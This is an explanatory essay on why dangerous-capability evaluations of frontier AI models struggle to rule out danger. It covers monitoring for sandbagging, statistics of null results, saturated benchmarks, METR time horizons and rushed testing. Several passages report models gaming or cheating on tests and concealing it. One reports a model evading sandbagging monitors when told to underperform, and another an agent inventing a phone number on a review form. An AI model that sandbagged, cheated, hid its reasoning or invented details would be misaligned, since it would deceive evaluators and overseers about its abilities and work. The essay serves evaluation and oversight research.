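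Monitoring is better at finding cheating than sandbagging. The monitor that METR used on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models, but only 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. It flagged seven of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. METR found no evidence that the model had held back, but admitted that it had no great way to rule this out. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning, and on the scores fitting the trend.

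A clean test record is hard to interpret. In its report on Sol, METR called the model's open cheating and concealment "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch worse behaviour, and said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already faced this problem with o3. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming (reasoning about being graded) fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the end of capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

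The reply became somewhat weaker in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. Researchers had also asked the models to follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Low scores are better because a model that can't control its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Astra could also do many more tasks with no written reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

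When told to underperform, Astra did so without being caught by monitors built to detect sandbagging, which is the finding most relevant to capability tests. OpenAI stresses that researchers had instructed the model to evade detection in these tests, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. These results don't show that Astra sandbagged on its real evaluations, but if it had, the usual check might not have revealed it.

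Monitoring a model's actions, rather than its written reasoning, is a better safeguard against sabotage than against sandbagging. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that could see both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught almost all of the sabotage. Sandbagging is harder to catch from actions because, as OpenAI points out, a deliberate failure and an honest one can consist of exactly the same actions.

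Fine-tuning offers a check that does not depend on readable reasoning. A sudden improvement, like those Greenblatt and colleagues often saw in their password-locked models, would suggest that the model had been holding back. But testers need good examples and permission to train the model.

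## What a failed attempt to find danger shows

Even if the testers worked hard and the model honestly tried, its failure on every dangerous task shows only that the method they used did not work on those tasks. The developer can't conclude from this that the model is unable to do those things, because another method might work. One success would be enough to show that some method works.

### How many failures are enough

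Even when a model fails every attempt, testers can calculate how high its success rate might be. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the model fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
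| 16 | 17% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the true rate were at this limit, an attacker who made as many attempts as the testers did would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That is the worst case consistent with the testers' failures. The true rate is probably lower, but anyone arguing that the model *cannot* do the task has to rule out this case.

For its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each of more than 100 hacking challenges and calculated how many it would solve with 12 attempts at each. It solved 2% of the professional-level ones. A model that fails all 16 runs of a challenge could still have a 17% chance of success per attempt, which would give it an 89% chance of solving the challenge within 12 attempts. GPT-4.5 is very unlikely to have been that unlucky on every challenge it failed, so the whole set is better evidence than any single challenge.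 OpenAI judged that GPT-4.5 did not reach its medium-risk threshold for hacking.

The formula covers only the tasks and set-up that the testers used. Sixty failures under a tight token limit don't show how often a model would fail under a looser one. AISI found that a larger token budget let models solve more of its cyber tasks.

### How far a negative result should move an opinion

A negative result is also stronger evidence if the test was likely to catch the ability. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and the test wrongly flags 5% of the 800 that don't. The other 760 harmless models pass. If the test catches 60% of the dangerous models, 80 of them also pass, so 80 of the 840 models that pass, or 9.5%, are dangerous. If it catches 95%, only 10 dangerous models pass, and the share falls to 1.3%.

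| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a negative result | Chance of danger after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 83% |

With the weaker test, a positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 12, while a negative result divides them by only 2.4. The negative result is weaker evidence because the test misses real dangers more often than it raises false alarms. The stronger test makes both errors at the same rate, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 19 and a negative result divides them by 19.

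Nobody knows the detection rate of a real dangerous capability evaluation. To measure it, testers would need many models already known to have the capability. Password-locked models are the closest available, but they are only a rough substitute for models with naturally hidden capabilities.

The starting estimate also matters, and it should rise as models improve. If experts put the chance that a model has the ability at 50%, a negative result from the weaker test still leaves it at 30%. A second test helps if it would miss the ability for different reasons than the first. In the original example, a second negative result from an independent test of the same quality would cut the chance from 9.5% to 4.2%. If both tests missed the ability because of the same token limit, the chance would stay at 9.5%.

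For the most serious harms, even the stronger test may not be good enough. To bring the estimated chance that a model has a dangerous ability from 20% down to 0.1%, testers would need to catch about 99.6% of the models that have it. A model with such an ability may never cause a catastrophe, so a developer might accept a chance above 0.1%, but the developer would have to justify the higher figure with something other than the test.

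### The premises behind an inference of safety

A developer has to make several assumptions to conclude that a model is safe because it failed tests for dangerous capabilities. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list three for an existing model: the testers have thought of every relevant way it could cause harm, the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They think a developer could perhaps justify all three when the risk is people misusing the model, but they see no way at present to justify them when the risk is the model acting on its own.

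For misuse, the testers need to find every route that a malicious person could find. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when the attacker is a government. Missing information can make it difficult whoever the attacker is. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on nuclear weapons without using classified material, and said that its judgement was "limited by what we can test". It also pointed out that fissile material is tightly controlled and that enrichment facilities are expensive and hard to hide. These are good reasons to think the risk is low, but they don't depend on OpenAI's tests. A model acting on its own might also notice routes to harm that no human has thought of.

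A model's failure at a proxy task supports a claim of safety only if the model could not cause the harm without being able to do the task. A model that fails questions about laboratory technique might still help a novice make a dangerous virus if the novice could learn the technique from a video. An evaluator who understands the threat as well as the attacker does can look for such workarounds. Barnett and Thiergart see no equivalent check for autonomous models, which might cause harm in ways that no human would try.

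Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. The kind of match needed depends on whether the claim is of safety or danger. A proxy that is easier than the real task is useful for ruling danger out, because a model that fails the proxy will probably fail the real task too, while a harder proxy is better for showing that the danger exists. METR relies on its software tasks being easier than real work. It has seen AI agents complete hour-long programming tasks but make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine, so it treats their benchmark results as a rough upper bound on what they can do in the real world.

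The third assumption is that there is no large elicitation gap. For misuse, evaluators only have to draw out more of a model's capability than the likely attackers could. They have to come close to the true limit of an autonomous model, because there is no group of users to outdo.

METR tries to fill this gap by asking developers for assurances. It introduced a checklist of questions when it evaluated GPT-5, and said the answers made it more confident that its results weren't misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. If a developer were mistaken or dishonest, METR might have no way to find out.

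Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and have outside experts review the justifications, and that development stop if the experts find the justifications inadequate. They think developers should still run evaluations whose assumptions can't be defended, since the results may be informative, but should not use those results to argue that a model is safe. At present, this standard would rule out any argument from tests alone that an autonomous model is harmless.

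Many people who are much more closely involved in testing accept the underlying point. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and AISI, attended a conference in Singapore in April 2025. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the resulting statement of research priorities, concedes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". It gives the example of a system that provided bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. It also says that existing measurements often have weak validity, which includes how well results carry over to real use.

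### A laboratory trial that found no clear effect

Biology question sets are a proxy for practical help in a laboratory, and a recent trial tested how good a proxy they are. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, as well as the internet. The others had only the internet.

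Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The researchers had chosen the models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, but the models gave participants no clear advantage in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

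The result does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few did in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For someone who began with a 20% suspicion that the models double those odds, a null result from a test with that detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would lower the suspicion to only about 14%.

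Other results favored the AI group. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got at least that far. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the help might have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely.

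This null result is more useful than a bare report of no significant difference because it comes with an interval. If the statistical model is right, a fivefold benefit is very unlikely for novices like these using mid-2025 AI models. A threshold defined as "meaningful" help would be harder to rule out, since many people would call a doubling meaningful.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. Some used the AI models very little, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. Practised users might have got more out of the same models, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

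### Safety claims without the reasoning

Hong and colleagues published their interval, the statistical power of their trial and its limitations, so readers can judge how much evidence the null result provides. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that readers of company safety reports usually can't do this. His main complaint was that the companies reported scores, often high ones, and then declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

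OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and described the fourth as close to saturation. It said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain why o3 had not already reached that point. Google DeepMind supported its judgement of Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice biology tests and no comparison with human performance. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, but not which tests led to that conclusion.

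Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation. On part of a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude and 0.24 for its successor, while METR had measured 0.51 for the older model. Anthropic had said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then raised the figure to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these cases because outsiders can't check elicitation systematically. These cases show that reported scores can be far too low, but not how often that happens.

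One commenter defended Anthropic's high bar for calling a model dangerous. The commenter argued that current tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or keep learning, so a high score may be weak evidence of real usefulness. If so, the companies could be right about the danger, but their readers would still need an explanation. Stein-Perlman was unsure how much any of this mattered, because he did not expect the results to change companies' decisions much.

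Reporting has remained a problem. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), evaluation reports mostly omit the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with the STREAM reporting standard and recommends greater transparency where disclosure is still limited.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR review part of one of its risk reports, along with some unpublished evidence. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its tests of autonomy no longer distinguished between models, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but says the evidence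 was not enough to show this.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five people initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR did not think Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but warned that such follow-ups could make the risk seem lower than it was. METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. If AI models did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

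METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any relevant field after months of public use. The lack of reports is also a negative result, from a much larger and more varied trial than any evaluator could run. But Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether to release the model, because it only became available after the release.

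### Probable limits instead of guarantees

Apollo's Hobbhahn doesn't expect evaluations to prove that a model will never do something, even with future methods, but he thinks they could help forecast the range of abilities people might draw out of it. Evaluators would measure how much a model improves as they spend more money and expert time on it, then estimate what someone with 10 or 100 times the resources might achieve, allowing for better methods. They would treat the model as dangerous if the upper end of the range crossed an agreed threshold. This would require evidence that progress in elicitation is predictable enough to forecast, and finding that it isn't would be a reason for caution.

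METR made a similar forecast in November 2025, although it projected the abilities of future models, not what better methods might get from an existing one. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it combined many plausible growth rates and starting points, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had equally capable models in-house well before release. At the 97.5th percentile, OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on its own against people trying to shut it down. It warned that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

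METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol two months after that forecast ended, but the results don't show whether the limit held. The estimate that counts cheating as failure fits the forecast, but the others are far above it.

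## Tests that the best models have outgrown

An inability argument needs a test that the model fails. Once a model passes nearly everything on a test, its developer can no longer cite that test as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Researchers call such a test saturated. Its scores also no longer separate the best models, which all do nearly as well as the test allows.

A test can usually still distinguish between models after it can no longer show that they fall short of experts. Transformer's January 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives an early example. Researchers released Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the part about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored about 79%. Better models could still score higher,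 but OpenAI could no longer use the result to argue that o1-preview knew much less than an expert.

### Why a high score does not show danger

A model's failure on an easy proxy task can help rule out a danger, but a model that passes may still lack everything else the dangerous work requires.

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that every dangerous model passes an easy biology quiz. While models are generally weak at biology, perhaps only 80 of the 800 harmless ones pass. Failing the quiz then clears 90% of the harmless models, and a model that passes has a 71% chance of being dangerous (200 of 280). Later, models improve at biology, and 760 of the harmless ones pass too. The quiz now clears only 5% of them, so the developer can rarely use it to argue that a model is safe. A pass is also little evidence of danger, because it raises the chance from 20% to just 21% (200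 of 960).

A model can also score high because it was trained on the benchmark. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. That wouldn't make the models safe, but it would make the score poor evidence of even the narrow skill the questions test.

### The zone of ambiguity in biology

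In February 2026, when Anthropic explained changes to its safety policy, it said its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but the tests were also not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Laboratory trials could in principle resolve this uncertainty, but the one by Hong and colleagues was too small.

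Anthropic responded by applying its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. It had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened the case. Persuading a competitor to accept burdens is much harder than protecting one's own model when it is unclear whether the model is dangerous.

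Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in the Transformer article that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was about right for biology at Anthropic. But METR was still making an inability argument about GPT-5.6 Sol for AI research in June 2026, although by then it relied mostly on evidence other than its own tests.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR designed its time horizon to avoid some of these problems by giving results in human working time, with no maximum score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether each one has been completed. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the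 length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

Testers adjust the agent software on a small practice set and then run the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, *p*, from the length of a task, *t*. One way to write that curve is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

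Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, so it doesn't have an even chance on each one. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

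### Where the measure stops

To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Suppose the longest tasks take 8 hours and the model succeeds on 80% of them. The formula then gives a horizon of 16 hours if β is 2, 32 hours if β is 1, and 128 hours if β is 0.5. With so few failures, METR would have little evidence about which value of β was right.

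According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original measure mostly took people 8 hours or less. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The longer tasks still narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the top of which fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

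The improvement did not last long. The table compares METR's 95% intervals for four models on the enlarged set. Understanding AI reported the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which could solve some of METR's hardest tasks.

| Model | 95% interval for the 50% time horizon | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4.1 |
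| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 hours to 66 hours | 13 |

In May 2026, a little over three months after enlarging its task set, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's June result for GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to interpret because of cheating.

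How METR analyses the data also matters more near the ceiling. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting the mistake in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier models' horizons less. The first three rows of the table predate that correction.

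### What METR's own staff concede

Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, described the measure's limits in a note METR published in January 2026. He thought many people overstated its precision. On the older task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

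Kwa also warned against applying the number to other kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but they are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. Even in software, real work is often badly specified and depends on knowing the history of a project. Tasks that a computer can grade also resemble those companies train their models on, so he thinks it is hard to build a test from them without overestimating how models will do on other work.

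Kwa also cautions that METR can't estimate the 20% and 80% horizons independently of the 50% one, because its curve has only two parameters. This matters for safety because an attacker who can try repeatedly may care most about what a model manages one time in five. A company deciding whether to automate a job may need the model to succeed 99 times in 100. Kwa estimates that measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

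Kwa stands by the trend, which he considers more important than any single model's horizon. Later reanalyses give him some support. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

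Fithian (2026) complicates the trend in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which re-estimates the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for an AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

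A steady trend helps forecast when models will become dangerous. But a developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know whether it has crossed a threshold, and the method is weakest at determining this, especially for the newest models.

### METR's longer suite

METR released a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concede that the problem remains in titling their report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

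*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Testers can still measure models' failures on tasks like these, but an expert has to do the marking.

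### A simulated attack that models learned to finish

AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps and is much harder than an ordinary hacking challenge. No model completed all the steps until April 2026, when one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint (a saved version of a model) did so in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two were equally capable, a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The first success mattered more than the increase, because until then a developer could have cited the failures as evidence that models could not complete a long attack. One completed attack refuted that claim for this network, though the test could still measure further improvement. The network was simulated, so the result doesn't show how the same model would do against a real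 company.

### Harder tests and what they cost

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed that developers plan for models outgrowing their tests by designing "limit evals", the hardest tests of a dangerous ability that anyone could run and use for a major decision. His example is a test of whether an AI model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon.

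Karnofsky thought a limit eval would be a backstop if models improved quickly and a target for the designers of cheaper tests. A quiz, for example, would be a good proxy if a model that failed it would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. He acknowledged that limit evals would be difficult and costly. Even the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues fell short of one, because its participants never had to complete a whole project.

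Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend giving agents a few long tasks in the real world and having people study the records closely. They had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write and submit the app, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed help once, when it could not find login details it had already received. The researchers later found in the records that it had also invented a phone number for Apple's review form.

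The experiment cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 of that building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. In another experiment that Kapoor and colleagues discuss, Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents build a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run.

At those prices, nobody will repeat the task hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their evaluations are hard to reproduce and can't rank models reliably, because results may vary more between runs than between agents. They designed the evaluations to find out what an agent can do in favourable conditions, so the results can give early warning of a capability but can't show that an agent lacks it. To bring the highest plausible success rate down to 1%, an agent would have to fail 299 times in a row, which would cost about $6 million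 for a single task at $20,000 an attempt.

Material for harder cybersecurity tests is expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws alone would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company told him not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would avoid the cost, but the test would become a real search for weaknesses in other people's software.

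### Whether harder tests restore the inability argument

Harder tests help for a while, because a developer whose model fails one can again argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. But if the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year. A test whose longest tasks now take just over a working week would then need tasks of about ten working weeks to last until next November. METR would have to pay people to spend ten weeks on each task or rely on estimates of how long the tasks take.

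The restored argument is also weaker than the original. A model that fails a basic biology quiz is probably far from being able to help make a weapon, so even a large elicitation gap might not matter. But a model that fails only a limit eval could be just short of the dangerous level, and somewhat better agent software or a larger token budget might take it past that point.

If a model passes a limit eval, though, the developer learns that it can do something about as hard as the dangerous task. This refutes the inability argument, whereas a saturated quiz can only leave it unproven. A company in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity would then have much stronger evidence to show governments and competitors.

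The argument may last longest for dangers that depend on judgement over long projects, such as fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas METR's tasks suggest that agents can do work that would take a person a working week. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on her organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, because tests that a computer can grade favour tidy tasks.

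That is good evidence that a long time horizon doesn't prove a model is dangerous. It is less reassuring about hacking, where a model can often check its own progress, as it can in METR's tidier tasks. OpenAI's agents are also improving on real work. Their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and had doubled by October.

Lawrence Chan, then at METR, told Transformer in January 2025 that he expected developers to stop arguing that a model cannot do dangerous things and start arguing that it cannot do them while people are watching it closely. Testers would then have to examine the safeguards. In control evaluations, which Shlegeris's organisation was developing, testers assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards and check whether it could. Chan said the field was then "not at all" ready to rely on such tests.

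## Tests that come too late

Evaluators have to write harder tests quickly because models keep improving. Once a test is ready, they need time to run it on each new model, and companies have been giving them less. Even a test that ends well before a model's release may come after the company's own staff have started using the model.

### How much harder a new test must be

In November 2024, Apollo Research called the shortage of good tests the "evals gap". Companies and governments were tying important decisions to evaluations, some of which nobody had yet written. Apollo said a small team could need several months of full-time work to build one good set of tests, and errors could still turn up afterwards. Its example was a benchmark of 2,294 real programming problems, many of which turned out to be badly specified or impossible to solve. Skilled engineers then had to check problems by hand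 to make a corrected version.

Apollo expected the gap to widen. A more capable model can do more things, so evaluators need more tests, and each one takes longer to write. It also predicted that companies would make decisions using whatever tests they had at the time rather than wait for better ones.

The faster models improve, the longer the tasks in a new test must be for it to remain useful. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *D* months, the longest tasks in a test meant to last *t* months must be 2^(*t*/*D*) times as long as those today's models can complete. For a test to last a year, that factor is 8 if the doubling time is four months, and about 3.3 if it is seven months, which was METR's original estimate for software tasks.

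That assumes the test is ready today. If it takes six months to build, models improve during those months too, and the designers have to aim much further ahead.

| Doubling time | Factor needed if the test is ready now | Factor needed if it takes six months to build |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 | 14 |
| 4 months | 8 | 23 |

Under AISI's tight token limit, the best models were recently able to complete cyber tasks of about two hours with an 80% success rate. If that length doubles every four months, a test that takes six months to build and lasts a year would need tasks of about 45 hours, more than a working week. This calculation relies on longer tasks being harder, which is only roughly true, and any test would last longer if progress slowed.

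### What happened to AISI's cyber tests

Designers also have to guess the doubling time, and AISI's own estimate changed quickly. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI estimates how long each of its cyber tasks would take an expert, having timed people on just over a third of them, and fits an exponential curve to the best models' results over time. In November 2025, this gave a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

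Suppose a designer in November 2025 had trusted the eight-month figure and planned a test that would take six months to build and last a year. For those 18 months, the table gives a factor of 4.8. If the doubling time were actually 4.7 months, models would catch up about ten and a half months after the work began, so the test would last less than five months. With a doubling time of four months, it would last three months.

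AISI was already running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the tight token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. AISI knew the limit understated what the models could do, but kept it for its trend measurements because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon. It is now building new simulated networks with active defenders.

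Apollo thought that more people and money could close the evals gap. They would let several teams write tasks at the same time, but neither can shorten an eight-week laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues ran a biology trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in 2026, by which time newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

A late test can also miss the period when its result would be most useful. In 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models, which stay on the developer's servers, released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a company needs six months to build a test for a new hacking ability, it may get its first clear result at about the time when anyone can download a model with the same ability.

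### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single rate-limited connection with other testers, so they soon hit the limit and could not run large tests in the time they had.

AISI's figures on token budgets show how much such a cap can limit testing. An evaluator who gives a model ten attempts at each of 100 cyber tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, may need 50 billion tokens. That is about 28,000 tokens a second over three weeks, or 116,000 over five days. Many attempts would end before the limit, but the evaluator doesn't know in advance how much that would lower the total. An evaluator who can't get tokens that fast has to cut the number of tasks, the number of attempts or the budget for each attempt,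 and each cut makes it easier to miss an ability.

Money becomes a constraint as tasks get longer. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, those 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000. But METR's 2024 protocol called for a budget of at least twice the cost of paying a human to do the task. For a 40-hour task and an expert paid $100 an hour, that budget is $8,000 per attempt. Six attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost up to $960,000.

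Evaluators are also getting less time to test each model, even though each new model needs more. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, says that reliable testing before release has become harder, as models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers have to read the records of runs to find cheating, which they can do only after the runs are over. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the result can depend heavily on this work.

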